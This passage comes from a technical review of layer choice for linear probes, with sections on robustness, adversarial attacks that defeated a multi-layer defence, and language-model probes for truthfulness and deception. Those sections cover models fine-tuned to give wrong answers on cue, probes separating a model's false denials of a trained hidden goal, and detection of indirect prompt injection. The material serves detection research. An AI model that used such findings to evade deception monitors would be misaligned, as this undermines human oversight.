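$$\mathrm{sens}_l = \left| 1 - \frac{\mathrm{dist}_l(D, T)}{\mathrm{dist}_l(D, D)} \right|.$$

A score of zero means the test images are as far from the training images as the training images are from one another. In CelebA and MultiCelebA, rare groups had much higher scores at the last layer than at intermediate layers. Common groups showed less separation between training and test images.

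Expanding the squares shows what raises the score. Write $\sigma_D^2$ and $\sigma_T^2$ for the total variance of the training and test features, and Δ for the distance between their centres. Then

$$\mathrm{sens}_l = \frac{\left|\sigma_T^2 - \sigma_D^2 + \Delta^2\right|}{2\sigma_D^2}.$$

The score can therefore be high because the centre has moved or because the test features are more spread out. For example, if a rare group's features have a variance of 1 in the training data and 4 in the test data, around the same centre, the score is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5.

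This matters because the photographs within a group need not change between training and test. A blond man in CelebA's test set should look much like one in its training set, and the group is difficult because such pictures are rare. A high score for that group probably reflects overfitting, with the network representing the images it trained on differently from new ones, rather than sensitivity to a change in the data. Neural collapse has a similar effect because it clusters the features of training images more tightly than those of new images.

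Overfitting would also explain why refitting the last layer on the original training data helps so little. Uselis and Oh suggest that the network may have memorised its rare training images. If so, the last layer already separates those images correctly, and training a new classifier on them corrects few errors. That classifier would still fail on new images from the rare groups. Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments support this explanation, because retraining the last layer on held-out images worked significantly better than retraining it on the original training images.

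For damaged pictures, the sensitivity score does compare images that differ, and it was again lower at intermediate layers of a ResNet-18. Uselis and Oh also compared each feature's distribution on clean and damaged pictures, and found that layers whose features changed more had lower accuracy. Stability isn't enough by itself, because a layer with random output unrelated to the image would have a sensitivity score near zero and be useless to a probe.

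### Controls for width and for linear probes

Since Uselis and Oh's probes use unpooled features, those on earlier layers usually have more inputs. To check whether this explains the gains, the researchers reduced every layer of a ResNet-18 to 512 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the features vary most. These are the average accuracies on CIFAR-10-C:

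| Layer | Original number of features | Accuracy with all features | Accuracy with 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8,192 | 74.3 | 71.4 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 75.3 | 74.6 |
| 7 | 2,048 | 70.4 | 71.3 |
| 8 (last) | 512 | 69.9 | 69.9 |

At equal width, layer 6 is still almost five points better than the last layer, layer 8. Here the gain does come from depth, because layer 7, the unpooled version of the last layer, is only slightly better than layer 8.

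The last layer might still contain the missing information in a form that a linear probe can't use. Uselis and Oh tested this by adding a hidden layer of 512 units to each probe. With these probes, the best intermediate layer of the ResNet-18 scored 75.7% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 71.0% for the last layer. For a vision transformer, the scores were 77.1% and 74.5%. On CIFAR-100-C, the transformer's best intermediate layer led by only 0.3 points.

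These controls are convincing for damaged pictures, but both used probes trained on pictures with the same damage as the test set. They show that earlier layers contain more usable information about such pictures, but not that this is why a probe trained on clean pictures is more accurate. Uselis and Oh also didn't run either control on Waterbirds or CelebA, where the zero-shot gains were much larger and the difference in width is greater.

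### Labels are still necessary to choose the layer

The main weakness of the zero-shot results is that they still depend on labelled target data. The probe trains without it, but Uselis and Oh chose the layer, the learning rate and the penalty on large weights by measuring accuracy on it. For Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiCelebA, they used the same held-out set that supplies the balanced examples for last-layer retraining.

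Anyone with that set could retrain the last layer on it instead. In the table above, this gives 92.9% instead of 87.1% on Waterbirds, 88.6% instead of 82.0% on CelebA, and 76.4% instead of 46.0% on MultiCelebA. The zero-shot results are still good evidence of what the layers contain, but they don't show a better method for someone who has the labels.

Refitting the last layer on the same training data raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 79.4% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 56.0% on CelebA. Uselis and Oh don't explain this improvement. Using target data to choose the settings may have helped them pick a penalty that reduced the weight on misleading cues.

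Always probing the same layer would avoid having to choose one. Uselis and Oh report that layer 7, the unpooled feature map of a ResNet, beat layer 8 on every dataset in their layer-by-layer comparison, whether or not target data were used for training. Layer 7 may be a reasonable default when the test data could differ from the training data, but it has not yet been shown to work when the training settings are also chosen using only the original data.

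### From clean pictures to damaged ones

Most of the networks in that study had been trained on the same dataset as the probes. Odonnat and colleagues ran a similar test with the 15 general-purpose vision transformers from their main study. They trained the probes on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and tested them on pictures with reduced contrast, Gaussian noise, motion blur, snow or speckle noise, each at three levels of severity.

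As the damage to the pictures became more severe, the average oracle gain over the usual last-layer probe grew, and the best layer was earlier in the network. This result is relevant to robustness because the probes had never trained on damaged pictures.

The fall in depth is surprising if early layers simply respond to fine detail, including speckles. It may occur because each block builds on the previous block's output, so a small disturbance can grow as it passes through the network. The best depth would then balance how easily the features can be separated against how much the damage has distorted them. Odonnat and colleagues did not measure how disturbances grow with depth.

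As with the harder datasets, part of the growing gain comes from a lower baseline, which leaves more room for improvement. The lower baseline can't explain why the best depth changes, although the best depth on clean pictures is uncertain when many layers score almost the same.

These gains also come from choosing depth and position together, so they don't show how much depth contributes alone. Finding the best combination required the results on the damaged test pictures. An engineer who had only the clean pictures would probably choose a later layer, and choosing the right depth in advance would require knowing how severe the damage would be.

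### Adversarial inputs

In 2024, probes at several depths briefly seemed to defend against adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that an attacker computes to make a particular classifier fail. In the usual test, the attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Robust accuracy is the share of images the classifier still gets right under attack.

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) fine-tuned a ResNet-152 on CIFAR-10, trained a linear probe at every layer, and attacked the network's final output. Most of the earlier probes lost little accuracy, and only those near the output gave the attacker's chosen class a high probability. Attacks on an early or middle layer likewise mainly affected nearby layers.

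However, an attack on any particular probe reduced that probe's accuracy to zero. The earlier layers had seemed robust only because they were tested with an attack on a different part of the network.

The proposed defence combined the probes, so that an attacker would have to fool many of them at once. A plain average would let one very confident probe decide the result, so Fort and Lakshminarayanan designed a rule called CrossMax. If $z_{lc}$ is the score that the probe on layer l gives to class c, the rule computes

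$$z'_{lc} = z_{lc} - \max_{k} z_{lk}, \qquad z''_{lc} = z'_{lc} - \max_{j} z'_{jc}.$$

The first step sets each probe's highest score to zero, and the second sets each class's highest score across the probes to zero. The final score for a class is the third-highest value of $z''_{lc}$ over the layers, so one or two probes with extreme scores can't make a class win by themselves.

The defence had other parts as well. The network received each image at four resolutions, with random noise and small shifts, and the strongest version combined three networks. Fort and Lakshminarayanan measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks:

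| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Several resolutions, final output only | 41.4 | 25.0 |
| Several resolutions, probes at many depths | 53.1 | 46.3 |
| Three such networks combined | 71.9 | 48.2 |
| The same three, with adversarial training | 78.1 | 51.3 |

The standard defence is adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. The best earlier results on the same benchmark used it and reached 73.7% on CIFAR-10 and 42.7% on CIFAR-100. On these figures, the probes at many depths added about 12 points on CIFAR-10 and 21 on CIFAR-100, and the full system set new records.

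Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that most of this robustness was not real. They used the released code to train a single network for each dataset, without adversarial training. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was again high, at 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, but it fell to 11% and 14% under stronger attacks designed for this defence.

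The first test had overstated robustness because of gradient masking. Attacks such as those in AutoAttack follow the slope of the classifier's loss towards changes to the image that cause an error. The random noise and the CrossMax rule made that slope erratic, so the attack often got stuck even though a successful change existed nearby. To check this, Zhang and colleagues modified the classifier so that every image was certain to have such a change within the allowed limit. The original attack found it only 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues' own attacks avoided the problem by averaging over the randomness and computing the changes on a smoother version of the defence.

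The first version of the re-evaluation reported robust accuracy near zero, but Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that its attack had exceeded the limit on changes. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, each starting from the previous round's altered image, so a colour value could change by as much as 160 instead of the permitted 8. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake, and the 11% and 14% figures come from their corrected version.

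Fort also attacked a stronger version of the defence that had probes on 54 layers, and reported a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. Both the network and the attack differed from those behind the 14% figure, so the two results don't conflict. Any such figure is an upper limit, since a better attack can only lower it.

Fort also argued that some successful attacks shouldn't count as model failures because they change what people see. At a lecture, the audience mostly chose the same labels as the model, road for an altered house and mountain for an altered sea. The test used only two images and a short list of possible answers. Zhang and colleagues found recognisable features of the wrong class in some of their own altered images but not in others.

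Zhang and colleagues attacked the complete defence, so their results don't show how much the probes at different depths contributed. The only evidence for the gains of 12 and 21 points is therefore the test that gradient masking had made unreliable.

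## Which layers suit probes for a language model's truthfulness and uncertainty?

Middle layers usually work better than the last one when a probe judges answers to unfamiliar kinds of question, although the best depth varies between models. Probes that use several layers can be more accurate still, but only if they combine the layers well.

Language models often give wrong answers as fluently as right ones. A probe can use a model's activations to estimate whether an answer is correct, and it adds little computation because the model produces those activations anyway. Other probes try to detect deception, where a model gives a false answer despite having the information to give a true one. People can label only a small share of the questions a model will receive, so both kinds of probe have to work on topics and formats absent from their training data. Under this train–test shift, the user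 typically has no labelled target data for choosing a layer.

### Uncertainty on unfamiliar questions

In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes to measure how quickly such estimates become unreliable. In the main experiments, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B answered questions from four datasets and summarised articles from two others. An automatic measure called AlignScore rated how well each response agreed with a reference answer, and the probe learned to predict that rating from the average of the response's token vectors. The main probe was a small network with three hidden layers rather than a linear probe.

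The researchers scored the probes by the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). They discarded responses one by one, starting with those the probe rated least reliable, and tracked the average quality of the rest. If A is the area under the resulting curve, then

$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{probe}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{random}}},$$

so 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no better than chance.

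Every probe had 1,800 training examples, and only the source of the examples changed. These are the average results for Llama on the three short-answer question datasets. The last column uses the probability that the model assigned to its own answer instead of a probe.

| Training data for the probe | Middle layer | Last layer | Answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
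| Nine other datasets, several tasks (leave-one-out) | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| One other question dataset | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 |
| Three summarisation datasets (different task) | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| One summarisation dataset | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

The middle layer leads by 0.09 on familiar data and by up to 0.49 on unfamiliar data. But on short answers, even the middle-layer probe does worse than the answer probability when its training data come from elsewhere. On long answers, both the probes and the answer probability score close to zero under this shift.

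Stacey and colleagues then compared layers in six models, using two datasets with short answers and one with long answers. The table shows the average PRR:

| Layer | Same dataset | Leave-one-out | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 before the middle | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 8 before | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 4 before | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Middle | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 4 after | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
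| 8 after | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 12 after | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Last | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

Stacey and colleagues describe the layers as broadly similar on familiar data. This is true from just before the middle of the network onwards, but the earliest layers are clearly worse. Across the second half of the network, scores on the same dataset fall by only 0.04, while scores after training on a different task fall from 0.20 to 0.05. An engineer who tested only on familiar data could easily conclude that the last layer was good enough.

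The small differences between layers on familiar data may still indicate which layer transfers best. In four of the six models, the layer that scored best on the same dataset also scored best after training on a different task. One of the four was Qwen-2.5-3B, the exception to the general pattern. Its best layer was eight layers past the middle, and even its last layer beat the middle one under shift.

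Most of these results come from a single training run, and results vary more between runs under distribution shift. When probes for Llama were trained on a different task and tested on SciQ, a set of science questions, the last-layer probe scored −0.33 in the original run but averaged −0.02 over five runs. The middle-layer probe averaged 0.29 over five runs, so it is still clearly better, but by a smaller margin than in the original run.

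The layer comparison used the non-linear probe, so a linear probe's scores might vary differently across layers. In the middle layer, a linear probe trained by gradient descent was about as robust as the small network (0.26 against 0.25 on a different task). A linear probe fitted by solving the least-squares equations exactly scored only 0.05. Llama's vectors have 4,096 numbers, more than the 1,800 training examples, so an exact solution can fit every chance pattern in the training set.

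Pooling mattered almost as much as depth. Across the six models, averaging over the response's tokens scored 0.20 on a different task, while using only the last token scored 0.08. On the same dataset, the scores were 0.59 and 0.57, so it is also hard to choose a pooling method from same-dataset results.

In most other comparisons across layers, the last layer is also not the best, but these comparisons usually use familiar data. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), probes for whether a mathematical problem has a solution mostly performed best in the middle-to-late layers, such as layer 16 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (2025) compared probes at layers 24, 28 and 32 for detecting hallucinations (false or invented content), and layer 32 did worst.

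*HALP* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in models that answer questions about images. Its probes predict hallucinations before the model begins to answer. In Gemma-3-12B, the AUROC of a probe on the question's tokens rose at each successive depth, from 0.72 to 0.93. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

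### Truth or output?

A late layer might be less reliable on new data because a probe there learns to predict what the model will say instead of what is true. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion weights, on each of 12 datasets. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and, when it contained Bob, to make a particular mistake, such as accepting a sum whose first digit was one too high.

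The researchers then trained linear probes at every layer, using only Alice's prompts, and tested them on Bob's. In the middle layers, the probes usually still identified the correct answer even though the model gave the wrong one. In later layers, results were less predictable, and some probes reproduced the model's mistakes.

The last layer still encoded the truth. When Mallen and colleagues trained a probe there on Bob's prompts with the correct labels, it reached an AUROC of 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice's prompts. The problem was that a probe trained on Alice's prompts could not learn to distinguish the truth from the model's output, since the two nearly always agreed on those prompts.

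Suppose a layer has two features, $ak$ and $bo$. Here k is +1 if a statement is true and −1 if it is false, o is +1 if the model will call it true and −1 otherwise, and a and b are the sizes of the features. In Alice's prompts, k = o. A probe with a penalty on squared weights will use the smallest weights that give the required score, which makes them proportional to a and b. Its score is then proportional to

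$$a^2 k + b^2 o.$$

When Bob's answer is wrong, o = −k, and the score becomes $(a^2 - b^2)k$. The probe identifies the truth if a is larger than b and copies the output if b is larger.

This would explain the effect of depth. The output head takes the last layer as its input, so the model's answer has to be prominent there, but it may be weak or absent in the middle layers. Mallen and colleagues did not measure the sizes of such features, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

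They proposed a way to choose a layer without any examples from Bob. It takes the earliest layer l that satisfies

$$\mathrm{AUROC}(l) - 0.5 \;\ge\; 0.95\,\big(\mathrm{AUROC}_{\max} - 0.5\big),$$

where both values come from held-out examples of the same kind as the training data. In other words, it looks for the first layer that is nearly as good as the best, before the output has had time to take over.

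In the hardest test, the probes trained only on Alice's easy questions and were tested on Bob's hard ones. With this rule, the best method averaged an AUROC of 0.79. The baseline, a last-layer probe trained to predict Bob's wrong answers, scored 0.53 against the truth. A last-layer probe trained and tested on Alice's prompts with correct labels scored 0.87. The best method therefore closed about three-quarters of the gap between these two probes.

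The rule can choose too early a layer. A similar rule, applied to the PRR scores for Llama-3.1-8B in the study by Stacey and colleagues, would choose the layer four layers before the middle one. That layer scored 0.18 on a different task, compared with 0.30 for the middle layer.

The experiment also made it likely that the truth would remain available in each model, because fine-tuning still required correct answers for Alice. A model trained to make the same mistake in every context would not need to keep computing the right answer.

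### Reading several layers at once

The best place to probe differs between models, even on the same questions. In *Beyond Token Probes*, Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025) trained separate probes at many combinations of layer and token to detect wrong answers about films. The best layers were near the middle in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B but near the end in Qwen2.5-7B. Using Mistral's best combination in either of the other models lowered AUROC by about 7 points out of 100.

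The ACT-ViT method stacks the activation vectors for every layer and every token of the response into a grid, like an image whose pixels are vectors, so there is no need to choose a single layer and token to probe. It shrinks the layer axis to eight rows by taking maximum values, allows up to 100 tokens, and passes the grid to a small vision transformer.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested three language models on five datasets, which gives 15 pairs. The single-position probe used the layer and token that did best on validation data. The averages in this table were calculated from the published results for each pair:

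| Method | Average AUROC | Pairs where it beat the single-position probe |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on one layer and token | 82.5 | – |
| Ordinary network on the whole grid | 79.2 | 1 of 15 |
| ACT-ViT, trained on each pair separately | 84.4 | 11 of 15 |
| ACT-ViT, trained on all pairs together | 85.5 | 14 of 15 |

The ordinary network used the same layers and tokens as ACT-ViT but did 3.3 points worse than a linear probe on a single vector. Extra layers evidently don't help if the probe can't isolate the useful parts. ACT-ViT gained about two points when trained on one model-dataset pair at a time, and another point when also trained on data from other models and datasets.

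These results don't show how much of the gain comes from depth, because ACT-ViT also uses many more tokens than the single-position probe. Testing a version that uses all tokens from only one layer would separate the two effects. In vision models, attention over all tokens of the last layer did about as well as attention over layers, so the extra tokens could account for much of the gain here too.

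ACT-ViT also worked on datasets left out of its training, where it beat the best method based on output probabilities in 13 of 15 cases. Bar-Shalom and colleagues didn't compare it with standard probes on this test because they consider the test impossible for them. But a probe trained on one dataset can be applied to another from the same model, as Stacey and colleagues did. Without that comparison, it's unclear whether reading several layers makes a probe more robust or only more accurate.

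In at least one case, adding layers did not improve the probes. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) trained probes to detect whether a model had read text containing an attacker's hidden instructions. Linear probes on one layer had an average AUROC of 0.964, while probes on three adjacent layers joined had 0.956. Adjacent layers have similar features, so joining them mainly gives the probe more weights to fit. Layers further apart might have helped more.

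There is little evidence on whether combining layers helps probes detect deception. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, compared four designs, all using activations from six layers spread between 30% and 90% of the model's depth. The simplest averages the scores of linear probes trained on each layer, leaving out probes that fit the training data poorly. The most complex is a small transformer that attends across tokens and then across layers. All four designs combine layers, so the comparison can't show whether six layers are better than one.

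The layer may also matter less for detecting deception than the data and instructions used for training. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) analysed 2,000 linear deception probes and found that the design of the system prompt (the instructions placed before a conversation) explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, far more than the choice of layer.

### What else could the probe be detecting?

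A probe learns whatever predicts its labels, which may be something that only correlates with truth or deception. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) reports AUROC values between 0.96 and 0.999 for separating honest from deceptive responses. However, Apollo Research, which produced the work, noted that the probe gave much lower scores to ordinary chat responses unrelated to deception. The probe may therefore partly detect text about deception, whether or not the model is being deceptive.

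A probe that relies on such a cue can fail completely when the cue changes. *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes*, a forum post, tested probes on five models and three datasets. The probes averaged between 0.88 and 0.91 on the dataset they were trained on, but only 0.468, slightly worse than chance, on the other datasets at the same layer.

Correctness labels have the same problem. On PubMedQA, a set of medical questions, AlignScore gave low ratings to answers that said only "yes" or "no". Stacey and colleagues found, however, that separating these from longer answers was not enough for good performance. When they trained a probe on GPT-5's ratings instead of AlignScore's, it scored 0.69 against GPT-5's ratings of new answers but −0.08 against AlignScore's. The probe had learned to predict GPT-5's particular measure of quality, which hardly agreed with AlignScore's.

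A probe for wrong answers can also rely on the difficulty of the question. If a model usually fails on a certain topic, recognising the topic is enough to predict many of its errors. Comparing only right and wrong answers to the same question can test for this. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) did this for ACT-ViT on Qwen2.5-7B. AUROC fell from 85.4 to 78.5 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but only from 82.8 to 81.9 on another question dataset. ACT-ViT therefore seems to detect more than difficulty, although difficulty probably helps it on TruthfulQA.

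Another control replaces the trained probe with a random one. Mallen and colleagues drew ten million random probes, reversed the sign of any that did worse than chance on Alice's easy questions, and tested them on Bob's hard ones. Reasonably accurate random probes were fairly common. A trained probe's good score on new data is therefore convincing only if it clearly beats the range of scores from random probes.

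Hollinsworth and colleagues mostly trained their probes on statements that contradict something earlier in the conversation, which a careful reader could detect from the text alone. To control more strictly for cues in the text, they tested the transformer probe on two models that both deny having a certain hidden goal. Only one had been trained to have that goal, so the same denial was false for that model and true for the other. With the models' written reasoning removed, the probe separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995. At a fixed threshold, it flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the true ones.

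The wording can't explain that result, but the two models have different weights, so their activations would differ even if both were honest. A second test partly addresses this by comparing a model's real hidden goal with other goals. Its best AUROC was 0.997, which an accidental difference between models would not produce, because the model stays the same and only the goal in the text changes.

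## How should a layer be chosen, and how much of the reported gain is real?

The safest way to choose a layer is to compare probes on labelled examples that resemble the data the final probe will classify, then measure the best one on a separate test set. Many papers instead report gains on the same examples they used to choose the layer. Gains of five points or more on large test sets are still mostly real, but a gain of one or two points on 2,000 test images may be largely luck.

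### Why the best of many layers looks too good

Suppose a network has 12 layers, and a probe on any of them would be right 80% of the time in the long run. With 1,600 test images, each measured accuracy has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1600}} = 0.01,$$

or one point. Some probes will score above 80% by chance and others below. If these errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of the 12 scores will be about 1.6 points above 80% on average. Someone who compares the best layer with the last would then find a gain of 1.6 points, even though depth makes no difference. With more candidates the figure rises, to 1.9 points for 24 layers and 2.5 for eight positions in each of 12 blocks.

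Averaging over many datasets doesn't remove this bias. The search includes the last layer, so the gain can never be negative, and there are no negative results to offset gains that arise by chance.

Correlated errors make the bias smaller. All the probes classify the same test images, and they tend to fail on the same difficult ones. If the errors of every pair of layers have a correlation of ρ, the error of layer l splits into a part s that all layers share and a part $t_l$ of its own:

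$$e_l = \sqrt{\rho}\, s + \sqrt{1-\rho}\; t_l.$$

The shared part raises or lowers every score equally, so it can't create a gap between layers. The bias is therefore multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. A correlation of 0.8 reduces it from 1.6 points to 0.7. For two probes with 80% accuracy, a correlation of 0.8 means exactly one of them is right on 6.4% of the images.

A separate validation set removes the bias. The engineer picks the layer with the highest validation score, then measures that layer and the last one on the test images. Luck on the validation images doesn't affect the test scores, so in this example the measured gain averages zero. The chosen layer may not be the best one, but its test score is an unbiased estimate of how well it works.

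### How much of the published gains could be luck?

If $a_l$ is the true accuracy of layer l and $e_l$ is its measurement error, then

$$\max_l\,(a_l + e_l) \;\le\; \max_l a_l + \max_l e_l.$$

On average, then, luck can add no more to an oracle gain than the expected size of the largest error. This allows a rough check of Odonnat and colleagues' results for DINOv2-L, which has 24 blocks with eight positions each. The largest of 192 independent errors averages about 2.7 standard errors. The last two columns below apply this limit to five datasets, counting only luck in which images are in the test set.

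| Dataset | Test images | Oracle gain | Most that luck adds, independent errors | Most that luck adds, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick doodles | 34,500 | 8.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Cell microscopy | 34,432 | 5.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Aircraft | 3,333 | 6.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 with speckle noise | 2,000 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Textures | 1,880 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.1 |

The gains on doodles, cells and aircraft are much larger than luck could explain. On speckle noise, luck could explain half the gain even with correlated errors, and on textures it could explain nearly all of the gain.

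A fixed rule such as Act@100, which always uses the last block's feedforward activation, is much less likely to look good by luck, because it uses the same position for all 270 model-dataset pairs. This is one reason to trust its small average gain more than a small oracle gain.

The small gains that Uselis and Oh found on variants of ImageNet are weak evidence that earlier layers work better. They chose layers on the test images because these sets are fairly small, but choosing this way inflates gains most when the test set is small. Their gains of about 25 points on CelebA and MultiCelebA are far too large to be explained by this bias, and they chose those layers on separate images.

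### Which data does each rule need?

An engineer can choose a layer with labelled target data, labelled data like the probe's training set, unlabelled data, or no data at all.

| Rule | Data needed | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on target examples | Labels from the target data | Labels are too few, or the data change again later |
| Best score on held-out training examples | Labels from the training data | Train–test shift changes which layer is best |
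| Shape of the features | Unlabelled examples | The link between inputs and labels changes, or tasks with the same inputs need different layers |
| Fixed position | None | The backbone, the pooling method or the amount of shift differs from the cases behind the rule |

Labelled target data is the best guide, but a small sample can't separate similar layers. At 80% accuracy on 100 examples, each layer's score has a standard error of four points. Even if two layers' scores have a correlation of 0.8, the difference between them has a standard error of 2.5 points, so a real two-point advantage would often go unnoticed. The engineer could also retrain the last layer on the same labels, which worked better on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiCelebA.

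Choosing a layer using held-out training examples works well under pretraining–downstream shift, because the probe's training and test data both come from the new task, but it can select the wrong layer under train–test shift. On Uselis and Oh's coloured digits, the last layer was best on data like the training set for both a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, so this method would have selected it. Once colour no longer predicted the label, layer 6 was best in the ResNet and layer 7 in the transformer.

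One remedy is to choose the layer using data that imitates the shift. An engineer with data from five hospitals could train on four, choose the layer on the fifth, and repeat this for each hospital. But the imitation has to be close. Uselis and Oh found that, even for the same type of image damage, the best layer on CIFAR-10-C was often not the best on CIFAR-100-C.

Unlabelled data can reveal a change in the inputs, but not a change in how the labels relate to them. In the coloured digits, training and test images look alike and only the link between colour and label changes, so no measure based on the images alone can detect the change. Selecting a layer using only unlabelled inputs also gives the same layer for every task on the same texts, although probes for sentiment and for subject can need different depths.

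Using a fixed depth requires no search, but it can't adapt to the test data. For example, when probes were trained on clean images, the best depth moved earlier as the test images became more corrupted, so no single depth suits every level of corruption.

### The Stable Geometry Index

Batra and colleagues designed the Stable Geometry Index to choose a layer from unlabelled text. For each layer, they pool every text into one vector and stack the vectors from a 10% sample of the data into a table. The singular values of this table, $\sigma_1 \ge \ldots \ge \sigma_q$, measure how far the vectors extend along each of q perpendicular directions. The index is a sum of four terms,

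$$G = R + C + S + P,$$

and the rule picks the layer with the highest total. Most of the measures below are first rescaled across the network's layers, from 0 for the lowest value to 1 for the highest. Square brackets mark a rescaled value.

The first term, $R = (1 - [x])^2$, gives a high score when the singular values fit a power law poorly. Under a power law, a plot of $\log \sigma_i$ against $\log i$ would be a straight line, and x measures how well such a line fits. Batra and colleagues interpret bumps and plateaus in the plot as structure that a smooth power law would lack.

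The second term uses the effective rank,

$$e = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \pi_i \log \pi_i\Big), \qquad \pi_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

If k directions are equally strong and the rest are negligible, e equals k. The term is $C = [e](1 + [e])$, where $[e]$ is the logarithm of e rescaled to between 0 and 1, so C runs from 0 to 2. Vectors that spread over many directions give a probe more features to use, although those directions may not separate the classes.

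The stability term S adds three numbers. Two depend on the condition number $\kappa = \sigma_1/\sigma_q$, which is large when the weakest direction is tiny compared with the strongest. One uses the value of κ and the other uses its rank among the layers. Both lower the score when κ is large, because a large κ can make a probe sensitive to noise. The third is the intrinsic dimension, estimated with TwoNN, and a higher dimension raises the score.

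The depth prior is $P = [d^4(1-d)]$, where d is the layer's depth as a fraction of the network. It peaks at d = 0.8. In a 12-layer network, layer 10 gets 1, layer 6 gets about 0.4, and the first and last layers get almost nothing.

The main test covers 383 evaluation groups, each a combination of a model, a dataset, a pooling method and a type of probe. Selecting layers with the index gained 1.20 points over using the last layer, while the oracle gained 3.00. The selected layer was among the three best in 51.7% of groups, compared with 38.9% for the last layer. In a 12-layer network, a randomly selected layer would be among the three best 25% of the time. Effective rank alone gained 0.45 points, and most other single measures, including entropy and intrinsic dimension, led to worse layers than the last.

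The index recovered 40% of the oracle gain (1.20 of 3.00 points), and its true share may be somewhat higher. Oracle selection uses the layers' evaluation scores, so some of its gain is luck. The index doesn't use those scores, so its gain isn't inflated in this way.

The depth prior makes the index less independent of labels than it seems, because it builds in the results of earlier studies that used labelled probes. Without it, the gain falls to 0.73 points. Batra and colleagues also report how much each term differs between the best layer and the last one. Adding up their averages shows how much the prior matters:

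| Task | Groups | Three geometric terms | Depth prior | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 191 | +0.44 | +0.26 | +0.70 |
| Sentence pairs | 144 | −0.31 | +0.54 | +0.23 |
| Sentence similarity | 48 | −1.12 | +0.71 | −0.41 |

A positive number means that the best layer scores higher than the last. On sentence-pair and sentence-similarity tasks, the geometric terms on average favour the last layer over the best one. The prior can't do this, because it always gives the last layer zero. The evidence that geometry itself identifies good layers therefore comes mainly from classification.

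The 383 groups also come from only 12 small encoders and eight datasets, and Batra and colleagues compared versions of the formula on those same groups. For next-token transformers, which they tested only on multiple-choice questions, the gain was 0.11 points. They later added four larger models with up to 4 billion weights and found average gains between 0.89 and 5.11 points, which is encouraging but based on only 57 results. The main tests drew training and test examples from the same datasets, so they don't show whether the index helps when the training and test distributions differ.

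Anyone who trains a probe already has labels, so the index mainly saves them computation. In this study, the geometric measures took 2.2 GPU-hours and the probes took 50.1. Both also needed the 14.2 hours spent running the models. The index is most useful for someone who must choose a layer before collecting labels.

### What else could create a gap between layers?

Even with a separate test set, a comparison can favour one layer for reasons unrelated to depth.

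| Difference | Which layer it favours | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Feature width | The wider layer when labels are plentiful, often the narrower one when they are scarce | Reduce all layers to the same width |
| Pooling | The layer with the better pooling method | Try the same methods at every depth |
| Regularisation | The layer that happens to suit a shared penalty | Tune the penalty for each layer |
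| Feature scaling | The layer with larger features, which needs smaller weights | Standardise each feature using the training data |
| Number of labelled examples | Often the narrower layer when there are few | Repeat the comparison with several training sizes |
| Search budget | The layer or method with more attempts | Give each one the same number of settings |

A ResNet's last layers are the widest with pooling, and its early layers are the widest without it, so an equal-width control like Uselis and Oh's matters in both cases. When a method adds a layer instead of replacing one, a fairer control adds features from a second network, as Evci and colleagues did.

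Width also changes the effect of regularisation. Suppose a probe needs a weight of w on some feature, and a wider layer contains k copies of that feature. The probe can give each copy a weight of w/k, so the penalty on squared weights falls from $w^2$ to

$$k\left(\frac{w}{k}\right)^2 = \frac{w^2}{k}.$$

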